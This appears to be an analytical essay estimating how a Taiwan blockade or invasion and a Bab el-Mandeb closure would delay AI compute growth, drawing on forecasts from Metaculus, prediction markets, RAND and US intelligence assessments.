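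A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggested that China could roughly match the United States in compute by cutting off Taiwan. This is unlikely within a few years because of the chips the United States has already installed. In the post's scenario, war and economic pressure burst America's AI bubble and let China lead by 2030. A crash could bankrupt data centre owners, but their chips would still work, and someone else could buy them cheaply.

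American chips are also easier to use together on a single large model. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues the opposite, that the United States would be much more vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan if China became independent of Taiwanese factories first. This is true of the flow of new chips, which matters more the longer a cut-off lasts. A three-year cut-off beginning in 2030, when China might have plenty of its own memory, would favour China more than one beginning in 2027. Chinese memory is unlikely to change the balance before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make in 2028, its output would be only about 11%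 of Nvidia's baseline.

American chip sales to China before a war could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give it more compute than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so such a sale would add about three million H100 equivalents to China's stock, and China would keep them during a later blockade.

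China could also gain chips through a settlement. The LessWrong post on war timelines suggests that Beijing might use a blockade to win looser export controls or access to TSMC's production, especially if American leaders did not yet think AI was very important. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year. China has more to gain from buying chips from intact Taiwanese fabs than from only denying those fabs to the United States.

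### The Red Sea by the same method

A closure of Bab el-Mandeb would barely affect the supply of chips, so any delay to AI would come from late equipment or lost investment. If every new data centre in the world opened 12 days late because ships had to sail around Africa, the growth of working compute would run 12 days behind schedule. The actual delay would be shorter, because most large sites are in the United States and get little of their equipment through the Red Sea.

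Lost investment could matter more. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) concluded that the most important direct effect of a long Hormuz closure might be the loss of funding from the Gulf states. It put Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI spending that could soon exceed $1 trillion. If AI companies lost $50 billion and didn't replace it, they would buy about 5% fewer chips. In the first formula, a 5% loss for one year delays compute by 12 days. If the money never came back, the delay would grow to about 20 days.

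Those estimates are for Hormuz. Closing Bab el-Mandeb alone would cost Gulf investors much less. But if both straits closed, Saudi Arabia would have more trouble selling the oil it now sends by pipeline, and its funds might have less to invest.

Higher interest rates after an oil shock could affect the biggest technology companies as well as Gulf money, because those companies increasingly depend on lenders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

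If borrowing costs rose so much that AI companies did not increase their spending for a year, chips would still become about 30% better value for money over that year. The stock of AI chips would grow from 50 million H100 equivalents to about 102 million instead of 125 million, a delay of less than three months. The companies' spending kept rising through both closures in 2026, so a complete freeze is a pessimistic assumption for a Red Sea closure. A freeze would have to last more than two years to delay AI compute by ten months, as a one-year loss of 90% of new chips would.

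## How likely the shocks are

Published estimates of the chance of a Taiwan conflict range from 1% to 40%, mostly because they describe different events over different periods. In late 2025, forecasters put the chance of an invasion at about 5% a year, and US officials have since become less worried about one in 2027. Estimates for a blockade go much higher, but few people made them. The best guide to the chance of a full closure of Bab el-Mandeb is what has happened there since 2023.

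### What 2027 means

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China might move against Taiwan within six years. Fox News traces the phrase "Davidson window" to that warning. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi Jinping had told the People's Liberation Army to be ready to invade by 2027, the army's centenary. China has never publicly confirmed such an order.

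Beijing expects its forces to be capable of winning a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to the Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). That date does not imply a decision to attack. Three months later, the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, concluded that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It added that Chinese officials see a high risk that an invasion would fail.

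Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, points out that this contradicts many people's interpretation of Burns. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) described it as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's position. But the two official statements are compatible, because an army can prepare for a war its leaders don't plan to start.

The most recent official view comes from a Reuters story of 1 October 2026, *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. In it, two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter said an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely. Xi's purges of the military have delayed its preparations, and Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If President Lai Ching-te wins again,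 one official said, "2028 becomes pretty sporty". The danger may therefore only have been delayed. Arizona's first packaging plants are due to open around then, so American buyers would still depend on Taiwan for most of their accelerators.

Neither ODNI nor the officials gave a percentage, and neither gave odds for a blockade. The National Interest (2026) criticised the March assessment for hedging on which kind of Taiwan crisis is most likely. The Star noted that ODNI did not explain its reasoning and that President Trump was taking a softer tone towards China at the time. The Washington Times (2026) accused the agencies of minimising the threat.

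Political pressure may have affected the wording, but analysts outside the US government reached similar conclusions. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the China analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said in March that the purges had effectively ruled out an invasion "for at least the next two years". The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) also thought Xi would probably hold back as long as Taiwan did not declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines. But it warned that Mao Zedong had sent unprepared troops into Korea in 1950, when he believed he had no choice.

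### Forecasts of an invasion

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. Its main question on the subject, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), had 886 forecasters by November 2025, and they gave a 10% chance of an invasion before 2028. They also gave 0.4% for "2026", but this covered only the last weeks of 2025, because Metaculus settles each part of the question on 1 January of the year named.

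A 10% chance over about 25 months is roughly 5% a year. If the risk were constant, the chance from December 2026 to the start of 2028 would be about 5%. The purges and the officials' comments in October suggest a lower figure. Forecasts had already fallen before then. Earlier in 2025, forecasters on the same Metaculus question had put the chance of an invasion at 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035.

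Manifold, where people bet with play money, bases its market on the Metaculus question. According to a comment there, an invasion counts only if China deploys at least 1,000 military personnel to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. Another commenter cites Sentinel, a forecasting group that put the chance of an attempted invasion by 2030 at 43%, with individual estimates from 20% to 70%.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, each "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a chance of about 5%. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* reports nearly 34,000 traders and $25 million of bets on the contract for this year. The contract pays out if China tries to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs. That includes Kinmen, an island a few kilometres from the mainland, so "yes" bettors could win even if no chip factory were threatened.

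Some of these markets are very thinly traded. During the Iran war, a share in a similar contract ending on 30 June cost 2.6 cents, according to Value the Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan*. Trading volume was $495, and a bet of about $9,000 would have moved the price by five cents, nearly twice what a share cost.

Low prediction market prices also tend to overstate small risks. Suppose everyone knows that an invasion within a year is impossible, and the market pays no interest on bets. A "no" share will pay $1 at the end of the year, but a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere won't pay more than about 96 cents for it. "Yes" shares can therefore stay at about 4 cents even though the true chance is zero.

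A prediction market can reflect inside information, but perhaps too late to be useful. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a spike in bets on the Iran war about an hour before the first strikes. An hour's warning of a Taiwan conflict might give Nvidia time to fly only a few planeloads of chips out of Taipei.

### Forecasts of a blockade or quarantine

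A blockade could stop chip exports without a landing, and forecasters consider it more likely than an invasion. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) shows a 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, or about 12% a year, based on forecasts from only 90 people.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a much lower estimate. In December 2025 the initiative's forecasters gave a 1% chance that the PLA would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the next six months, or about 2% a year. The two estimates could be consistent if forecasters expected the danger to rise steeply after 2026, but the two groups probably just disagree. These sources don't allow an estimate much more precise than 2% to 12% a year.

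The only forecast for a quarantine comes from another Metaculus question, will_aldred's *Will China impose a customs quarantine on Taiwan before the following years?* In 2024, 11 people put the chance at 29% before 2030 and 43% before 2035. These odds are lower than those for a blockade, which is odd because a quarantine needs less force and China could call it off more easily. With so few forecasters, one or two changing their minds could reverse the order.

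| Event | Chance | Deadline | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 10% | Before 2028 | November 2025 | casens |
| Invasion | 30% | Before 2030 | Early to mid-2025 | Metaculus |
| Invasion | about 3% | 30 June 2026 | During the Iran war | Value the Markets |
| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 1% | 1 June 2026 | December 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
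| Blockade | 40% | Before 2030 | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Quarantine | 29% | Before 2030 | 2024 | will_aldred |

Metaculus forecasters also gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. This is well below the 40% for a blockade, which suggests they expect most blockades to end without a Chinese takeover.

### What the experts' 70% means

TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* describes a poll of nearly 450 specialists, which the Atlantic Council carried out in autumn 2025 and published in *Welcome to 2036* (2026). The 70% is the share of specialists who expect China to use force, not the probability that it will. If 70 of 100 experts thought an attack 55% likely and the other 30 thought it 20% likely, 70% would expect one, but the average estimate would be 44.5%.

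The answers also vary a lot from year to year. In the Atlantic Council's first survey, *Welcome to 2033*, 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, though only 12% agreed strongly. The share fell to 50% the next year and then rose to 65%, according to *Welcome to 2035*. China's forces did not change that much in a year, so the swings probably reflect the news or changes in who answered.

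The Council on Foreign Relations asks specialists each year about the coming year only. Its surveys rated a Taiwan conflict "moderate likelihood" every year from 2020 to 2025, the Taipei Times reported. For 2026, specialists gave at least a 50% chance to a "cross-strait crisis", which could be far milder than a blockade. But they gave the same rating to 28 of the 30 possible conflicts. If those ratings were right, we would expect at least 14 of the 28 to happen in that one year, which seems too many. The surveys are therefore better for ranking dangers than for estimating how likely they are. Chinese specialists also ranked the Taiwan Strait first in a Tsinghua CISS survey of China's external security risks in 2026.

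### Checking forecasts of a rare event

The first part of the Metaculus invasion question covered whether China would invade Taiwan before 2025. Forecasters scored 90.6 on it, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns zero. That corresponds to an average estimate of about 6% for an invasion that did not happen. The score is good, but answering 0% every day would have earned a higher one.

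Even a decade of peace would do little to show whether the annual risk of invasion is high or low. Ten years would pass without an invasion 60% of the time if the risk were 5% a year, and 90% of the time if it were 1%, so a peaceful decade would favour the lower figure by only three to two. China has not invaded Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since 1949, but it lacked the ships to try for most of that time, so the long record is weak evidence about the risk in 2028.

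Intelligence agencies have an advantage when an attack is close, because they can see preparations that forecasters can't. The United States publicly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine weeks ahead. An invasion of Taiwan would need even more visible preparation, with troops and ships gathering along China's coast. A quarantine would give less warning, since China's coast guard already patrols near Taiwan. For the next few months, official assessments are probably the best of the three sources on an invasion. For 2030 and later, officials are guessing about decisions that Xi may not have made yet, and a large group of forecasters may do as well.

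### Bab el-Mandeb

Published odds for the Red Sea are scarce. The Nation Thailand's *Global flashpoints* reports that American specialists gave Houthi attacks on Israel and on shipping a medium likelihood for 2026. That rating doesn't distinguish between a single missile attack and a closure of the strait.

Traffic through Bab el-Mandeb has been below its 2023 level for most of the three years since the Houthis seized the *Galaxy Leader*, so some disruption in 2027 is very likely. But a full closure, if that means losing nine tenths of normal traffic for a month, has not happened in those roughly 37 months. The lowest count, during the fighting for the strait in October 2026, was about a third of the 2023 level and covered only three days.

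If the chance of a full Red Sea closure were 5% a month, or nearly one in two a year, the chance of going 37 months without one, as has happened, would be only 15%. At 1% a month, it would be 69%. The 5% monthly figure therefore looks too high, but 37 months is too short a record to distinguish a yearly chance of 10% from one of 20%.

The Houthis' actions support the lower figure. In July they threatened to close the strait but soon limited the ban to Saudi-linked ships. Closing the strait to everyone would anger countries that now leave the Houthis alone. A full closure is more likely to come from mines or from fighting on both shores, as in Hormuz, where ships couldn't rely on a promise of safe passage. A probability of about 10% for 2027 seems reasonable, and a settlement between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia would lower it.

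### Whether chips prevent a war

Taiwan's chip industry may affect the odds of a conflict. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the industry protects the island because China would lose chips its own factories need and the United States would fight to keep its supply.

In *The Chain of Peace*, a War on the Rocks article about their academic study, Pham and Scholten (2026) report that trade still deters armed conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. Trade with Europe didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, where it could capture and use farmland, gas and neon. Chips are different because no country makes everything a fab needs. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could work with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, since it could seize the fabs and run them. But TSMC needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. These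 chokepoints, inputs that only one company or country can supply, make conquest unprofitable.

This is a good argument against invading Taiwan to get chips, but China could have other reasons to attack, such as denying those chips to the United States. Export controls also keep ASML's best machines out of China already, which weakens the threat of losing them. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade prevents war only while leaders expect it to continue. If he is right, each new export control weakens the deterrent a little.

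The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that chips matter much to Beijing's goal of unification with Taiwan. China's leaders claimed the island long before AI chips existed, and Xi has tied unification to his personal legacy. Chinese regulators are also considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC, which would make little sense if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its fabs.

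Beijing can want control of Taiwan for historical reasons and still wait because the likely losses are too great. ODNI expects it to weigh its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. Chips could affect US intervention, since they are a large part of why Taiwan matters to Washington. They probably influence when and how China acts more than what it wants.

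Some people who expect very powerful AI soon think chips make war more likely. American companies add far more compute each year than Chinese companies do. These people argue that if AI will bring decisive military power, China's chances of taking Taiwan get worse every year, so it should cut off the chip supply while it still can.

This argument would persuade Xi only if he believed that AI will be decisive and that a cut-off would stop the United States in time. The second belief would be hard to defend, because the United States already has about seven times as much compute as China and would keep it. China's best models are also only months behind America's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so China has less reason to gamble on a war. The argument would be stronger if China no longer needed foreign chips and American AI began to pull away.

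Moving fabs abroad could also change the odds. Many in Taiwan worry that each fab in Arizona gives Washington one less reason to defend the island. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears instead that TSMC's American investment could work like "a large bribe" that draws the United States into a war with a nuclear power over interests that matter little to most Americans.

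The worry in Taiwan makes more economic sense, since a country that can make its own chips loses less when Taiwan's supply stops. Goldstein's point is political, and a company that employs thousands of people in Arizona does gain political support in Washington. Neither effect is likely to be large this decade, because about 70% of TSMC's new plants are being built in Taiwan and the Arizona plants still can't finish an AI accelerator. The American plants also don't reduce China's own losses from a war.

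### Whether one shock makes the other more likely

Ships that are blockading Iran can't patrol near Taiwan, and the United States has fired missiles at Iran that it might need against China. Value the Markets suggested that Beijing could see an opportunity in the depleted missile stockpiles, but traders put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan by June below 3%.

China has not attacked Taiwan in the nine months since the Iran war began, and US officials became less worried that it would during that time. This is only weak evidence that Beijing ignores the opportunities such a war creates, because purges left its army less ready in the same months. Missiles also take years to replace, so US stocks could still be low in 2028, when the officials expect the danger to rise.

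The Iran war may have made Beijing more cautious. *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term* (Strom, 2026) cites a Reuters report that US officials think China learned from Ukraine and Iran that any attack must be fast and must not turn into a long war. If China doubts that it can win quickly, an attack is less likely. But the need for speed also makes a slow blockade less attractive relative to an invasion, which would do more damage to the fabs.

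There is little sign that China and Iran would plan the two shocks together. ODNI says the relationships among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are limited and mostly bilateral, and that talk of "adversary alignment" overstates them. The war postponed a meeting between Trump and Xi, but they met in May and again in September.

It is easier to imagine a war over Taiwan leading to a Red Sea closure than the reverse. The war would pull American ships out of the Middle East, and the Houthis or Iran could then threaten shipping with less risk of an American military response.

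If a Taiwan blockade or invasion has a 5% chance each year, a full closure of Bab el-Mandeb has a 10% chance, and the two are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 0.5%. If a closure doubled the chance of a Taiwan conflict, the chance of both would rise to 1%. A partial closure is much more likely than a full one to coincide with a Taiwan conflict. If Hormuz were still shut when a quarantine of Taiwan began, the island would already have lost a third of its usual gas supply.

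### What a 10% chance does to an AI timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a conflict that would delay advanced AI by 2.5 years, roughly the eventual delay if 90% of chip supply disappeared permanently. AI then arrives 30 months later in 10 out of 100 possible futures and the other 90 are unchanged, so the average arrival date is three months later (10 × 30 ÷ 100).

The median, the date by which AI has arrived in 50 of the 100 futures, may move less than the average. If the forecaster was sure that AI would arrive in 2028 or 2029, with every month equally likely, the original median was the end of 2028. With the conflict included, AI has arrived in only 45 futures by then. Reaching 50 takes about six more weeks, because AI arrives in 3.75 of the unchanged futures each month. If the forecaster had instead spread the possible dates evenly over ten years, the median would move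 by three months, the same as the average.

The chance of a late arrival changes more. The first forecaster had ruled out an arrival after 2029 and now has to give it a 10% chance.

A blockade could matter more than an invasion in this calculation. A blockade that stopped 90% of new chips for a year would delay AI compute by about ten months. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a blockade before 2030 at 40%, which makes the expected delay four months, more than in the example above. The RAND forecasters' rate of about 2% a year implies a chance of about 8% over the same period and an expected delay of less than one month.
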